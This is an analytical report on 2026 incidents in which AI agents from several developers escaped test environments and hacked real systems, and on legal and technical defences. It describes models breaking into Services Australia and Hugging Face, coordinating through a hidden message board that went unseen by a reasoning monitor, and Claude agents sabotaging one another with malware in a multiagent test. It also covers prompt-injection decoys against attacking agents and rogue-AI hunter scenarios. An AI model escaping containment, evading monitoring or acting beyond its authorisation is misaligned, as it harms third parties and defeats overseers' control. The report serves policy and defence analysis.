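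A wider scan of 481 million records found no other case of similar severity. The evaluation organisation METR is to investigate the four incidents independently. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute reported a separate case on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. This time the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

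### OpenAI's incidents

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the Medicare break-in in Australia from documents that the government released to parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent running without the usual safeguards was gathering information on medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.

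The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records or deleted anything, so the harm seems to have been small. However, Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that three other government systems might also have been compromised.

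OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, 29 days later and 83 days after the break-in. It sent an email to an address where the public reports vulnerabilities, and staff first read it almost 36 hours later. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The government was slow too, and the prime minister's office did not learn of the incident until nine days after the email.

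OpenAI's better-known case had a different cause. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a cyber intelligence agency, describes a test to measure the maximum hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype. The models escaped their test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the test's solutions.

Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* recounts a conference talk in which two OpenAI employees said that several copies of the model had used an internal software library as a message board for sharing exploits. OpenAI cleared the board and closed the vulnerabilities behind it, but a model that was still running rebuilt the board within two days. The system for monitoring the models' reasoning had not alerted staff, who discovered the activity through an unrelated outage.

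OpenAI could probably have prevented the Hugging Face breach. It saw models escaping in late May and let the test continue, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). This affects its legal responsibility, because it is harder to call an event unforeseeable after seeing something similar. OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly on 21 July. It was less open about another group of agents that took over a German wiki, confirming the incident only after Reuters reported it, according to Nolan (2026) in Fortune.

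Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies. Four leading developers have now had such incidents, so the causes are unlikely to be specific to one company's methods.

### The European Commission and the research exemption

The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, after the known break-ins at Medicare and Hugging Face, although the rules had already applied for a year. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its annual sales. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but it found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. The requests cover security, outside evaluation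 and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

On 6 December the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. It might open formal investigations that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

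The companies' best defence may be Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters argues that this exemption probably puts the Hugging Face breach outside the reporting rules, because the model was unreleased and the test was internal. The duty to report serious incidents applies to developers whose models are already on the market. He sees this as a structural gap, because companies run their most demanding tests before release.

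Other lawyers disagree. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable, although future ones may not be. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that the Act may cover models they never release. Pistillo notes that a company may put an AI system "into service", and so bring it under the Act, by making it available to its own staff in the EU. But he thinks tests before such internal use are arguably exempt.

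If a company later sells a model in Europe, the Commission can plausibly examine how it tested that model, because the code of practice describes risk assessment as a duty throughout a model's life, including its development before release. This argument is much weaker for a prototype that never leaves the laboratory. The Hugging Face test combined GPT-5.6 Sol with such a prototype, so the case could depend on whether Sol was already on the market and what part it played in the test.

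The Act also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but it defines such testing as a planned trial outside a laboratory. An accidental escape does not fit that definition well, even though the agents attacked real computers.

Even where the reporting duty applies, the law does not make clear how serious an incident must be before it must be reported, as Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes. The Commission told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems.

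### The American and Australian responses

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It is using its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices, which has no exemption for research. That power suits a case about misleading safety claims better than one about an intrusion into another company's server, where the FTC would have to show substantial harm to consumers.

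Australia had no dedicated AI safety law to apply to the Medicare incident. The incident led the government to set up a taskforce and order a rapid review, and strengthened its case for AI safety legislation in 2027. A duty to notify victims promptly would address the most obvious failure. Notifiers would also need a reliable way to reach victims, because OpenAI's email sat unread in a public inbox.

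### Rules for offensive research

Researchers who build a worm to study it need rules too, and most of these are voluntary. Guan and colleagues in Toronto followed the ethical guidance of USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference. Under this guidance, researchers identify who might gain or suffer from a study and decide whether the benefits justify the risks. The Toronto group placed this discussion before their paper's introduction. They argued that society needs evidence of the threat to prepare defences, but acknowledged that criminals could use their methods.

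The Toronto researchers kept the network barriers out of the worm's reach, built containment features into the worm, and used a check at start-up to confirm that each machine was running what they had approved. Anthropic's exercises lacked an equally firm barrier, since the models had only been told that they were offline. Toronto's precautions may not be enough for stronger models, such as OpenAI's, which escaped by finding a vulnerability in their barrier.

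Guan and colleagues plan to release their test network and containment methods openly so that others can test defences safely. The worm's code and the experimental data remain restricted, and vetted researchers will have to accept conditions to use them.

Biologists have also debated withholding details. In 2011 an American advisory board asked two journals to omit the methods from studies of bird flu that could spread between ferrets. The board reversed its advice the next year after reviewing revised versions of the papers, and both appeared in full. One obstacle to withholding the methods had been the lack of a practical system for sharing them with scientists who needed them. The Toronto group's vetting process is meant to provide such a system for its worm, but other laboratories are not obliged to adopt similar rules.

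The well-established practice for a researcher who finds an individual vulnerability is to tell the software's maker privately, often allow about 90 days for a patch, and then publish. This works less well for an AI-driven worm, because no single company can patch every weakness the worm might find. Guan and colleagues went to government bodies instead and called for common standards for building and testing such systems.

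## How automated defence works, on one's own machines and on others'

The owner of a network can automate almost any defence on it without asking anyone. A defence that acts on other people's machines needs authorisation, and its mistakes affect people who never agreed to it.

| Defence | Trigger | Who authorises it | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and isolation | Suspicious activity | The network's owner | Disconnects a healthy machine or misses a quiet intruder |
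| Decoys | Contact with a fake machine | The network's owner | The attacker recognises the fake |
| Automated patching | A new software version or a scan | The software's maintainer, then each machine's owner | The patch hides the flaw or adds another |
| Court-authorised removal | A criminal investigation | A judge | Comes late and leaves the flaw open |
| Japan's active cyber defence | Signs of a serious attack | An independent commission | Disrupts an innocent owner's server |
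| Hacking back | An attack on a company | Usually nobody can | Hits an earlier victim |
| Counter-worm | Its author's decision | Nobody | Disrupts the networks it is meant to protect |
| Hunter-killer AI | A catastrophic loss of control | A government | Loses to its target or escapes control itself |

### Detection and isolation

Detection software looks either for the code of known malware or for unusual behaviour, such as a printer that suddenly contacts a hundred computers. Looking for known code works well against a conventional worm, whose copies are all alike. An AI-driven worm varies its attacks, so defenders have to rely more on detecting unusual behaviour, which produces more false alarms.

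Suppose detection software examines a million events a day, ten of which belong to an attack. If it catches all ten and wrongly flags one harmless event in a thousand, it raises about 1,010 alarms, and 99 per cent of them are false. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson pointed out this problem in 1999. Software that disconnected a machine at every alarm would do more damage than most intruders, so owners usually let the software act without approval only when the evidence is strong, and send the other alarms to an analyst.

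Security software isolates a machine by blocking all its connections except the one to the defenders' console, so they can still examine it. If the software does this before the average infected machine has infected one other, the outbreak dies out. The Toronto worm took days to spread through 33 machines, which would give an automatic system plenty of time, provided it recognised the worm.

An attacker can also fake signs of infection on an important server so that the automated defence isolates it. The security software is another risk, because it has high privileges on every machine. On 19 July 2024, without any attacker involved, a faulty update to the security company CrowdStrike's detection software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world.

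### Decoys

A decoy, or honeypot, is a fake machine or service that no legitimate user has any reason to contact, so it raises few false alarms. It can also waste an attacker's time. After Code Red appeared in 2001, the programmer Tom Liston wrote LaBrea, a program that answered connection attempts to a network's unused addresses and kept the connections open without doing anything. This could tie up Code Red but not a worm like Slammer, which did not wait for replies.

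Decoys are well suited to slowing AI-driven worms because these worms use so much computing power on each machine. If a network has 33 real machines and 99 decoys, and the worm puts the same effort into each, it wastes three-quarters of that effort and spreads about a quarter as fast. This advantage shrinks if the worm learns to recognise decoys, which often look emptier or more vulnerable than real machines.

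Decoys can also carry hidden instructions that manipulate an attacking AI agent, as a prompt worm manipulates an AI assistant. In 2024, Dario Pasquini and colleagues at George Mason University built Mantis, a system that plants such instructions in fake services. It can lead an attacking agent into an endless tree of fake folders, or get the agent to run a command that gives the defender access to the attacker's machine. Mantis succeeded in more than 95 per cent of their tests, but these used models from 2024, and developers have since worked to make models resist hidden instructions.

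Palisade used a similar trick to look for AI attackers on the internet. Its decoys contained instructions that only a language model would follow, and measured how quickly the visitor responded. Of about eight million attack attempts over three months, Palisade flagged eight as possibly coming from AI agents. An agent that ignored the instructions would not have been counted.

### DARPA's two contests

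Detection, isolation and decoys all leave the underlying vulnerability in place. DARPA has run two contests for systems that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help.

In the August 2016 final of the Cyber Grand Challenge, seven systems attacked one another's programs and defended their own for several hours. The programs ran on a simplified operating system made for the contest. Installing a patch took the program out of service for a round, which lost the system points, so it had to decide whether each patch was worth installing. Mayhem won $2 million despite malfunctioning partway through. It then entered a hacking contest against human teams and finished last.

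The AI Cyber Challenge of 2023 to 2025 dropped the attacks on rivals and used real open-source software. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe its design. The organisers planted 63 vulnerabilities, most of them modelled on past ones, in programs such as the network analyser Wireshark. Seven finalists, chosen from 42 teams, ran their systems for about 143 hours without intervening. A patch earned up to six points, and an input that triggered a vulnerability earned up to two. Late answers earned half as much, and inaccurate ones reduced the score.

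According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent), submitting patches in 45 minutes on average. In the semi-final a year earlier, they had found 37 per cent and patched 25 per cent. In the final they also found real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 and report that the systems patched 12 of them.

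DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task, much less than the cost of repairing a flaw. It counted as a task any successful patch, demonstration of a flaw, check of a bug report or bundle of these. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives total spending of $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. At $152 per task, that total implies about 2,400 successes, many of which must have concerned the same flaws. Dividing the total by the 43 planted flaws that were patched gives about $8,300 per flaw. A single system would probably spend less per flaw, because the seven teams repeated one another's work.

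About half of the planted flaws could be found without advanced AI. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of varied inputs until something crashes, and it found 34 of the 63. The contest systems found 22 that it missed, mainly because language models could work out what kind of input the software expected. But reliability decided the result. The second- and third-placed systems stopped working less than two-thirds of the way through the contest's seven phases, while the winner, Team Atlanta's, scored in all seven. Another system produced more than 1,200 demonstrations of a single flaw and then crashed.

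Many patches were also wrong in ways that automatic checks could not detect. Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler AI agents the inputs that triggered each flaw and asked them for patches. Human reviewers rejected 38 per cent of one agent's patches that had passed every automatic test, and 46 per cent of the other's. Some patches stopped an infinite loop after a fixed number of turns, which hid the mistake that caused the loop. Others removed a crash but introduced a new bug. Among the contest systems, 84 per cent of Team Atlanta's patches were correct, compared with 32 and 23 per cent for two other teams.

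### Finding and patching flaws in 2026

AI models have since become better at writing patches. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports that the best agents of early 2026 correctly patched about 45 of the 63 contest flaws, compared with 33 for a 2025 agent. The team ran each agent only once, so small differences between agents mean little. About a fifth of the best agents' apparently successful patches were wrong.

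Results are much worse on harder flaws. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) found that when models received a mixture of correct and incorrect information, only 26 per cent of their patches fixed the problem without weakening security elsewhere or wrongly changing the program. When the researchers also excluded fragile patches, about 17 per cent dealt with the root cause, according to eSecurityPlanet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*. CyberScoop gives an overall success rate of 47 per cent. The test covered six complex vulnerabilities and two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since replaced.

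Automated flaw-finding has advanced faster. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025.

Anthropic then began a much larger search with Claude Mythos through Project Glasswing, which also gives selected companies access to the model. Anthropic's (2026) disclosure dashboard covers only open-source software. By 2 November, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible vulnerabilities. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 per cent as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of 680 projects, and the maintainers had released patches for 629 of those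 vulnerabilities, about one in eight.

The confirmed share is less impressive than it looks, because the firms reviewed only a sixth of the findings, and the share includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't consider worth fixing. More than 3,200 of the reports went to maintainers without outside review. Anthropic says that human review is the bottleneck, and that it has confirmed more flaws than it has the capacity to report.

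VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher, reporting only 217 flaws fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that 217 counts the flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while 629 includes every flaw for which a maintainer has released a patch. He also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. VulnCheck concludes that the danger was exaggerated, because attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. The low number of exploited flaws is weak evidence for this, because a programme that got flaws fixed before attackers found them would produce the same result.

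VulnCheck's complaint about the burden on maintainers is better founded. Of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service to the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, the maintainers rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities and rated six as minor, while nine were still pending. Anthropic's model also tends to overrate severity. In one analysis that Cornelißen cites, it rated 91.5 per cent of its findings as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way.

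Checking findings before reporting them reduces the burden on maintainers but limits how many anyone can report. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Cornelißen's small scheme checked and reported 120 flaws, and maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of them.

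People still make the final decision. A person must approve every patch in a scanning service that Anthropic announced in August 2026, according to TNW (2026). Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, partly because patching had fallen behind the discovery of vulnerabilities.

### Removing malware with a warrant

When owners do not clean their machines, the US government can sometimes do it for them. Since December 2016, the federal rule on search warrants (Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure) has allowed a single judge to authorise remote access to hacked computers in five or more judicial districts, without a separate warrant from each. Investigators must make reasonable efforts to notify the owners, but may do so after gaining access.

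In early 2021 intruders exploited vulnerabilities in Microsoft Exchange, which runs the email of many organisations. They left behind web shells, small programs that let them return even after the owner patched the server. Microsoft disclosed the flaws on 2 March. Many owners removed the shells, but hundreds of American servers still had them in April, when a Texas court authorised the FBI to remove them. Agents connected to each shell, copied it as evidence and ordered the server to delete it.

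The FBI did not patch the servers or look for other malware, so an owner who did nothing could be hacked again the next day. But limiting the operation in this way made it safer, because deleting one known file is much less likely to break a server than installing a patch. Critics objected that the government had entered private computers before telling their owners. Some lawyers also questioned whether a rule about searching for and seizing evidence should cover repairs.

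A later case involved a worm, a version of the spying software PlugX that copied itself through USB sticks. The US Justice Department attributes that version to hackers paid by the Chinese government. Its operators had abandoned the internet address from which they controlled it, and in 2023 the French security company Sekoia took over the address for $7. Sekoia found that the malware would delete itself on command. Working with the French authorities, the FBI obtained nine warrants and removed PlugX from about 4,250 American computers between August 2024 and January 2025. The command did not clean infected USB sticks, which could reinfect the computers.

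Both operations depended on being able to send commands to the malware. The Toronto worm has no central server to take over, so investigators might have to break into each machine, using whatever vulnerability that machine had. A warrant may also come too late. The Exchange warrant came 38 days after Microsoft's disclosure. In that time, a worm that doubled every two days could have infected more than half of 75,000 vulnerable machines. An American warrant also does not authorise the FBI to clean computers abroad.

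### Japan's active cyber defence law

Japan's parliament went further in May 2025 by allowing the government to act against servers, including those abroad, before an attack does damage. The law lets the government analyse technical data, such as addresses, from internet traffic that enters, leaves or crosses Japan. It excludes purely domestic traffic and the content of messages because the constitution protects the secrecy of communications. If the data reveal a server being used to prepare or carry out a serious attack, the police may enter it and disable the attack. The armed forces may also do so when the prime minister orders them to respond to an especially sophisticated foreign operation.

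An independent commission must approve each intervention in advance, but in an emergency officials can act first and report afterwards. They must also consult the foreign minister if the server is abroad. The law takes effect in stages, and the whole system is due to be operating by 2027.

The emergency exception makes the law more useful against a fast outbreak than an American warrant, but it removes the outside check when officials are most likely to make a mistake. Attackers usually work from computers they have taken over, so the server Japan disables may belong to a foreign clinic or school. A government that takes France's view of sovereignty could call the intervention unlawful even if it stopped a real attack.

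### Letting companies hack back

Companies under attack cannot use such powers, and in most countries the ordinary hacking laws apply to them even if they only want to retrieve their own files. In 2017 the American representatives Tom Graves and Kyrsten Sinema proposed to change this with the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act. The bill, which Congress never passed, would have given companies a defence against prosecution if they went outside their own networks to identify an attacker or disrupt an attack. They would have had to notify the FBI first, and could not have destroyed other people's data.

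Supporters of letting companies counter-attack argue that the police can investigate only a small share of attacks and that large technology companies often know more about the attackers. Opponents reply that a company may hit the wrong target or provoke a foreign government. Worms make the first risk especially serious, because the computers spreading them may belong to victims. An automatic counter-attack on the computers spreading the Morris worm would have hit universities that were victims themselves. An attacker could also route an attack through a hospital to provoke a counter-attack on it.

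Mantis shows how easily an automatic defence can extend from the defender's own machines to someone else's. It can use a decoy to waste an attacking agent's time, in which case the defender acts only on its own network. But the decoy can also get the agent to open up the machine the agent is running on, which gives the defender access to a computer that may belong to an earlier victim.

Companies have a lawful alternative to hacking back. Since 2010 Microsoft has repeatedly asked American civil courts for control of the web addresses that botnets use. Control of these addresses cuts the operators off from their botnets without entering anyone's computer. Going to court takes longer than hacking back and does not work against a worm that needs no such address.

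### Welchia and the case for counter-worms

The Blaster worm began spreading on 11 August 2003 through a Windows vulnerability that Microsoft had patched less than a month earlier. A week later an unknown author released Welchia, also called Nachi, which entered computers through the same vulnerability. Welchia deleted Blaster, downloaded and installed Microsoft's patch, and restarted the machine. Its author also programmed it to remove itself in 2004.

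Welchia removed Blaster from many machines, but its search for new ones overwhelmed networks with traffic. Each infected machine sent a short message to one address after another to see which would answer, and many machines did this at once. Welchia delayed check-in at Air Canada, clogged the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps, and in September shut down the system that the US State Department used to check visa applicants. It also fetched the patch only for some language versions of Windows, and it left open a second vulnerability through which it also spread.

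The worm's end date came too late to limit this traffic, because the worst disruption happened within weeks. Its author could not have tested the load on a few machines at home, a problem Morris had also had with his own worm.

The argument for counter-worms is that they can repair machines whose owners never patch them, which leaves fewer machines for a harmful worm to infect. Hajime, a worm discovered in 2016, is a more favourable example than Welchia. It spread among badly secured cameras and routers and closed some of the openings that the Mirai malware used. It carried no known destructive payload and displayed a message from its author, who claimed to be "just a white hat, securing some systems". But restarting a device undid the protection, and the author could have sent new instructions to hundreds of thousands of devices at any time.

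A counter-worm also starts behind the harmful worm. The slow outbreak modelled earlier doubles every two days and needs about 12 days to grow from 1,000 infected machines to half of 75,000. A counter-worm released from one machine at the start of those 12 days needs about 32 days to reach half, even if it spreads equally fast and can also take over infected machines. By then the harmful worm has infected nearly all 75,000 machines. The counter-worm therefore cleans infected machines but prevents very few infections, unless its author can start it from thousands of machines or make it spread faster, which would create even more traffic.

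Another objection to counter-worms is that they change machines without the owners' consent. A patch or a restart can break a machine that somebody depends on, such as a hospital scanner, and the counter-worm's author does not know which machines those are. Under the rule in Morris's case, the author's good intentions are not a defence.

Automatic updates offer most of the benefits of counter-worms, with the owner's agreement. The software's maker can test a patch, release it in stages and stop if machines start to fail. The remaining argument for counter-worms applies to devices whose makers have gone out of business or never offered updates. Internet providers could instead disconnect these devices when they are infected, or block their traffic.

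### Sending AI to hunt AI

The most far-reaching proposals would release AI programs to fight other AI programs on any machine those others had reached. Vermeer (2025) examines this idea for RAND in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. In his extreme scenario, an AI system has escaped human control, has spread or is about to spread around the world, and threatens the survival of the US government or human well-being in general. He considers only measures that the United States could take quickly and alone.

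One option against a rogue AI is "digital vermin", an idea Vermeer credits to his colleague Edward Geist. These programs would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up processing power on pointless calculations, leaving less for the AI. They would need to break into new systems, adapt to different machines and, ideally, carry a kill switch. Vermeer treats the switch as optional because the AI might find and use it, and because recovery might matter less than survival. The vermin would not remove the AI, and they would also take computing power from people.

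The other option is a "hunter/killer" AI, which would follow the rogue AI onto infected machines and delete it. It would need the same ability to break in, and it would have to defeat an opponent that adapts while staying reliably under human control. Vermeer doubts that it could do both, because strict limits might make it lose to a rogue AI that has none, and giving it enough freedom to win might turn it into a second rogue AI. He sees one advantage for the hunter, which is that it could run in whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to gather computing power from scattered devices.

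Vermeer assumes that defenders could obtain the hacking ability they need, because the rogue AI would presumably already have it. That does not follow if the rogue AI is more capable than anything its makers still control. He also describes the vermin as narrow tools with little or no independence, which is hard to reconcile with their rewriting themselves to survive.

He compares the two AI tools with shutting down the internet and with exploding nuclear weapons in space to destroy electronics. He suggests trying the AI tools first because they would do less damage. But he calls them speculative and warns that they could cause unintended harm or escape control. He concludes that existing technical measures are unlikely to be reliable, and he mainly recommends preventing the situation from arising.

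Participants in an earlier RAND exercise, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025), were similarly pessimistic. They were asked to advise the US president during a simulated global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In four runs, they chose incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI acting by itself. Many thought current capabilities were inadequate and that a rogue AI might be nearly impossible to stop once it had spread so widely. They wanted a detailed response plan before any crisis.

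In *Import AI 467*, an issue of his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark responded to the Toronto worm by writing that people may need to release their own AI agents onto the internet as "kinds of white blood cells" against hostile ones. He did not explain who would release the agents, what they could do on a stranger's computer or how anyone would recall them. They would be a form of ordinary detection software if they only watched the networks of owners who had invited them. If they entered other machines to remove infections, they would be counter-worms with Welchia's problems of traffic and consent, and an AI model might also mistake a healthy program for a hostile one.

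## Whether autonomous defence makes autonomous attack easier

Automated defence makes some attacks easier, mainly because a patch can reveal a flaw to attackers before most system owners have installed it. AI models found flaws much faster in 2026, but repairs lagged far behind. Over several years defenders may gain more than attackers, because a repair removes a flaw for good.

### One skill with two uses

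Searching software for flaws is the same work whether the aim is to repair them or exploit them. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Claude Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mythos is also good at writing exploits for Firefox.

Claude Opus 4.6 was good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them, and Mythos closed most of that gap within months. Halstead and Righetti think writing exploits and writing patches may both depend on general programming ability. If so, a developer that trains a model to repair code better should expect it to become better at attack too.

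### How a patch helps attackers

A patch often adds a check that rejects dangerous input. Anyone who compares the old and new versions of a program can find the check and work out which inputs the old version should have rejected. *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, 2008) describes software that did most of this automatically. It produced an exploit for each of the five Microsoft programs it was tested on, usually within a few minutes and once in under 30 seconds. The paper notes that defenders could also use the method to prove that a flaw is dangerous and decide what to repair first.

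Brumley and his co-authors counted as an exploit any input that broke a safety rule, even if it only crashed the program. Errata Security's blog post *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) objected that these were not working exploits, and that the software automated only one of many steps, and only in certain cases. This was a fair criticism in 2008, but AI models can now do many of the other steps. Mythos produced its first exploit for a newly patched Windows flaw within 31 minutes, though this was a proof of concept and may need more work to become a reliable attack.

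In 2008, when it took about 24 hours for 80 per cent of computers to check for a new Windows patch, Brumley and colleagues warned that the first people to receive a patch could attack everyone still waiting for it. One remedy they discussed was to send the encrypted patch to all machines, then release the short key to everyone at once. This would help with slow delivery, but not with owners who put off installing the patch.

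### When a patch leaves machines more exposed

Suppose that the share of machines still without a patch after t days is e^(−t/30), which means that owners take 30 days on average to install it. If attackers have an exploit one day after the patch comes out, 97 per cent of machines are exposed at that point. Adding up the exposed share over all later days gives

∫₁^∞ e^(−t/30) dt = 30·e^(−1/30) ≈ 29 days of exposure per machine.

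Now suppose the defender who found the flaw keeps it secret and leaves it unfixed for a year. Attackers either find it at the start, with probability q, and every machine is exposed for 365 days, or they never find it. The expected exposure is then 365·q days, so leaving the flaw unfixed is worse only if q exceeds 29/365, or about 8 per cent.

Faster installation lowers this threshold sharply:

| Average time to install | Exposed after one day | Days of exposure in a year | Patching is better if q exceeds |
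|---|---|---|---|
| 144 days | 99% | 132 | 36% |
| 30 days | 97% | 29 | 8% |
| 7 days | 87% | 6 | 1.7% |
| 1 day | 37% | 0.4 | 0.1% |

The first row corresponds to half of users installing a patch within 100 days, which Halstead and Righetti give as typical for 2008 to 2014. They lack good recent data, but think that 90 per cent of users of popular software now install a patch within half a month to three months. The 30-day curve reaches 90 per cent after 69 days. Owners can patch faster in an emergency. In 2021, they patched 80 per cent of Microsoft Exchange servers within 10 days when attackers were already exploiting the flaws.

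In this example, faster exploit writing has already added most of the exposure it can. If attackers needed 30 days to write an exploit, exposure would be 11 days per machine. Cutting the writing time to one day raises exposure to 29 days, but cutting it further to 31 minutes adds only one more day. Defenders now have much more to gain from installing patches faster than from trying to slow exploit writing.

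The example assumes that an exploit always follows a patch and that attackers find an unpatched flaw either at the start or not at all. If they were equally likely to find it at any time in the year, the threshold would double to about 16 per cent. The example also assumes that the flaw disappears after a year, though many last much longer. It counts days of exposure, which suits slow attacks better than fast worms. Slammer infected nearly all its targets within ten minutes, so the share of machines exposed when such a worm starts matters most. Even if owners took only a week on average to install a patch, 87 per cent of machines would still be exposed after one day.

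The most important uncertainty is whether attackers would find a given flaw on their own. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7 per cent of secretly held flaws each year. At that rate, when patches take 30 days to install, patching reduces exposure only if the flaw would otherwise stay in use for more than about 20 months.

AI has probably raised the rate at which different searchers find the same flaws. According to figures from VulnCheck, Anthropic had marked more than a fifth of the findings in its public ledger as duplicates by November 2026. Some may be repeats of Anthropic's own reports, and most of the other finders were probably defenders. But if attackers search with similar models, their chance of finding the same flaws could easily exceed 8 per cent, and keeping a flaw secret would then be the more dangerous choice.

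### Leaked tools and stolen models

Attackers can also reuse the tools themselves, as they did with the NSA's stolen exploits and the testing framework Artex. A closed model is harder to copy. Organisations in Project Glasswing use Mythos through Anthropic or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Someone who broke into one of these organisations might be able to use the model for a while, but Anthropic could cut off access. Stealing the weights would be much worse, because the thief could keep the model and remove its safeguards.

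Anthropic's May and June 2026 progress reports on Glasswing do not mention any leak or theft of Mythos. This is weak evidence that none occurred, since a company may not notice a theft or may not announce it.

The harm from the theft of a model also depends on how soon attackers could get a similar one anyway. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted in June that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. If that is right, a theft in June would have given attackers this capability up to a year early.

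### Letting machines act on their own

Defending a network at machine speed means letting software act without human approval. People who get used to this may accept autonomous attacks more readily, though there is little direct evidence that they do. Security software has isolated suspicious machines automatically for years, but governments still restrict what defenders may do on other people's computers. Even Japan's active cyber defence law normally requires an independent commission to approve such action.

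There is better evidence that autonomous programs can come into conflict without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes an experiment with three copies of the same Claude model. The researchers told each copy to rewrite a program on a shared server in a new programming language, a different one for each copy. None knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran the test 120 times for each model, for up to four hours each time.

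With every model tested, the agents quickly assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and stopped rival programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. Anthropic calls some of this code self-replicating malware.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of runs, whereas most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended with one agent locking out the others or did not end. But the Mythos models often locked out their rivals before negotiating, so greater ability did not simply make the agents more peaceful. In many of the truces across all the models, the agents removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked a human to intervene.

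The experiment shows that agents can escalate without hostile intent behind their orders. Two companies' defensive programs could do the same on a shared system if each mistook the other's activity for an intrusion.

Anthropic's test is much weaker evidence about worms or conflict between states. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* may suggest a worm, but Anthropic's published examples concern control of one shared server, not code spreading to new machines. The agents also had enough control of that server to lock one another out, which rival organisations would not normally grant each other. Anthropic based the test on behaviour it had seen in real use, but did not say how common that behaviour is.

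Agents can also do harm without fighting. In another of Anthropic's tests, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity and flooded it by checking it up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Counter-worms that used such agents could overload networks, as Welchia did in 2003.

### How rivals interpret defensive work

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) summarises part of his argument, which is that states feel more threatened by one another and have more reason to strike first when attack is easier than defence.

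Jervis thought the dilemma was also worse when states could not tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and models that find flaws are hard to classify as either. A foreign government could see the thousands of unrepaired flaws that Anthropic has found as a stock of potential weapons, whatever the company intends. The US government evidently considers these models strategically important, since it used export controls in June 2026 to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

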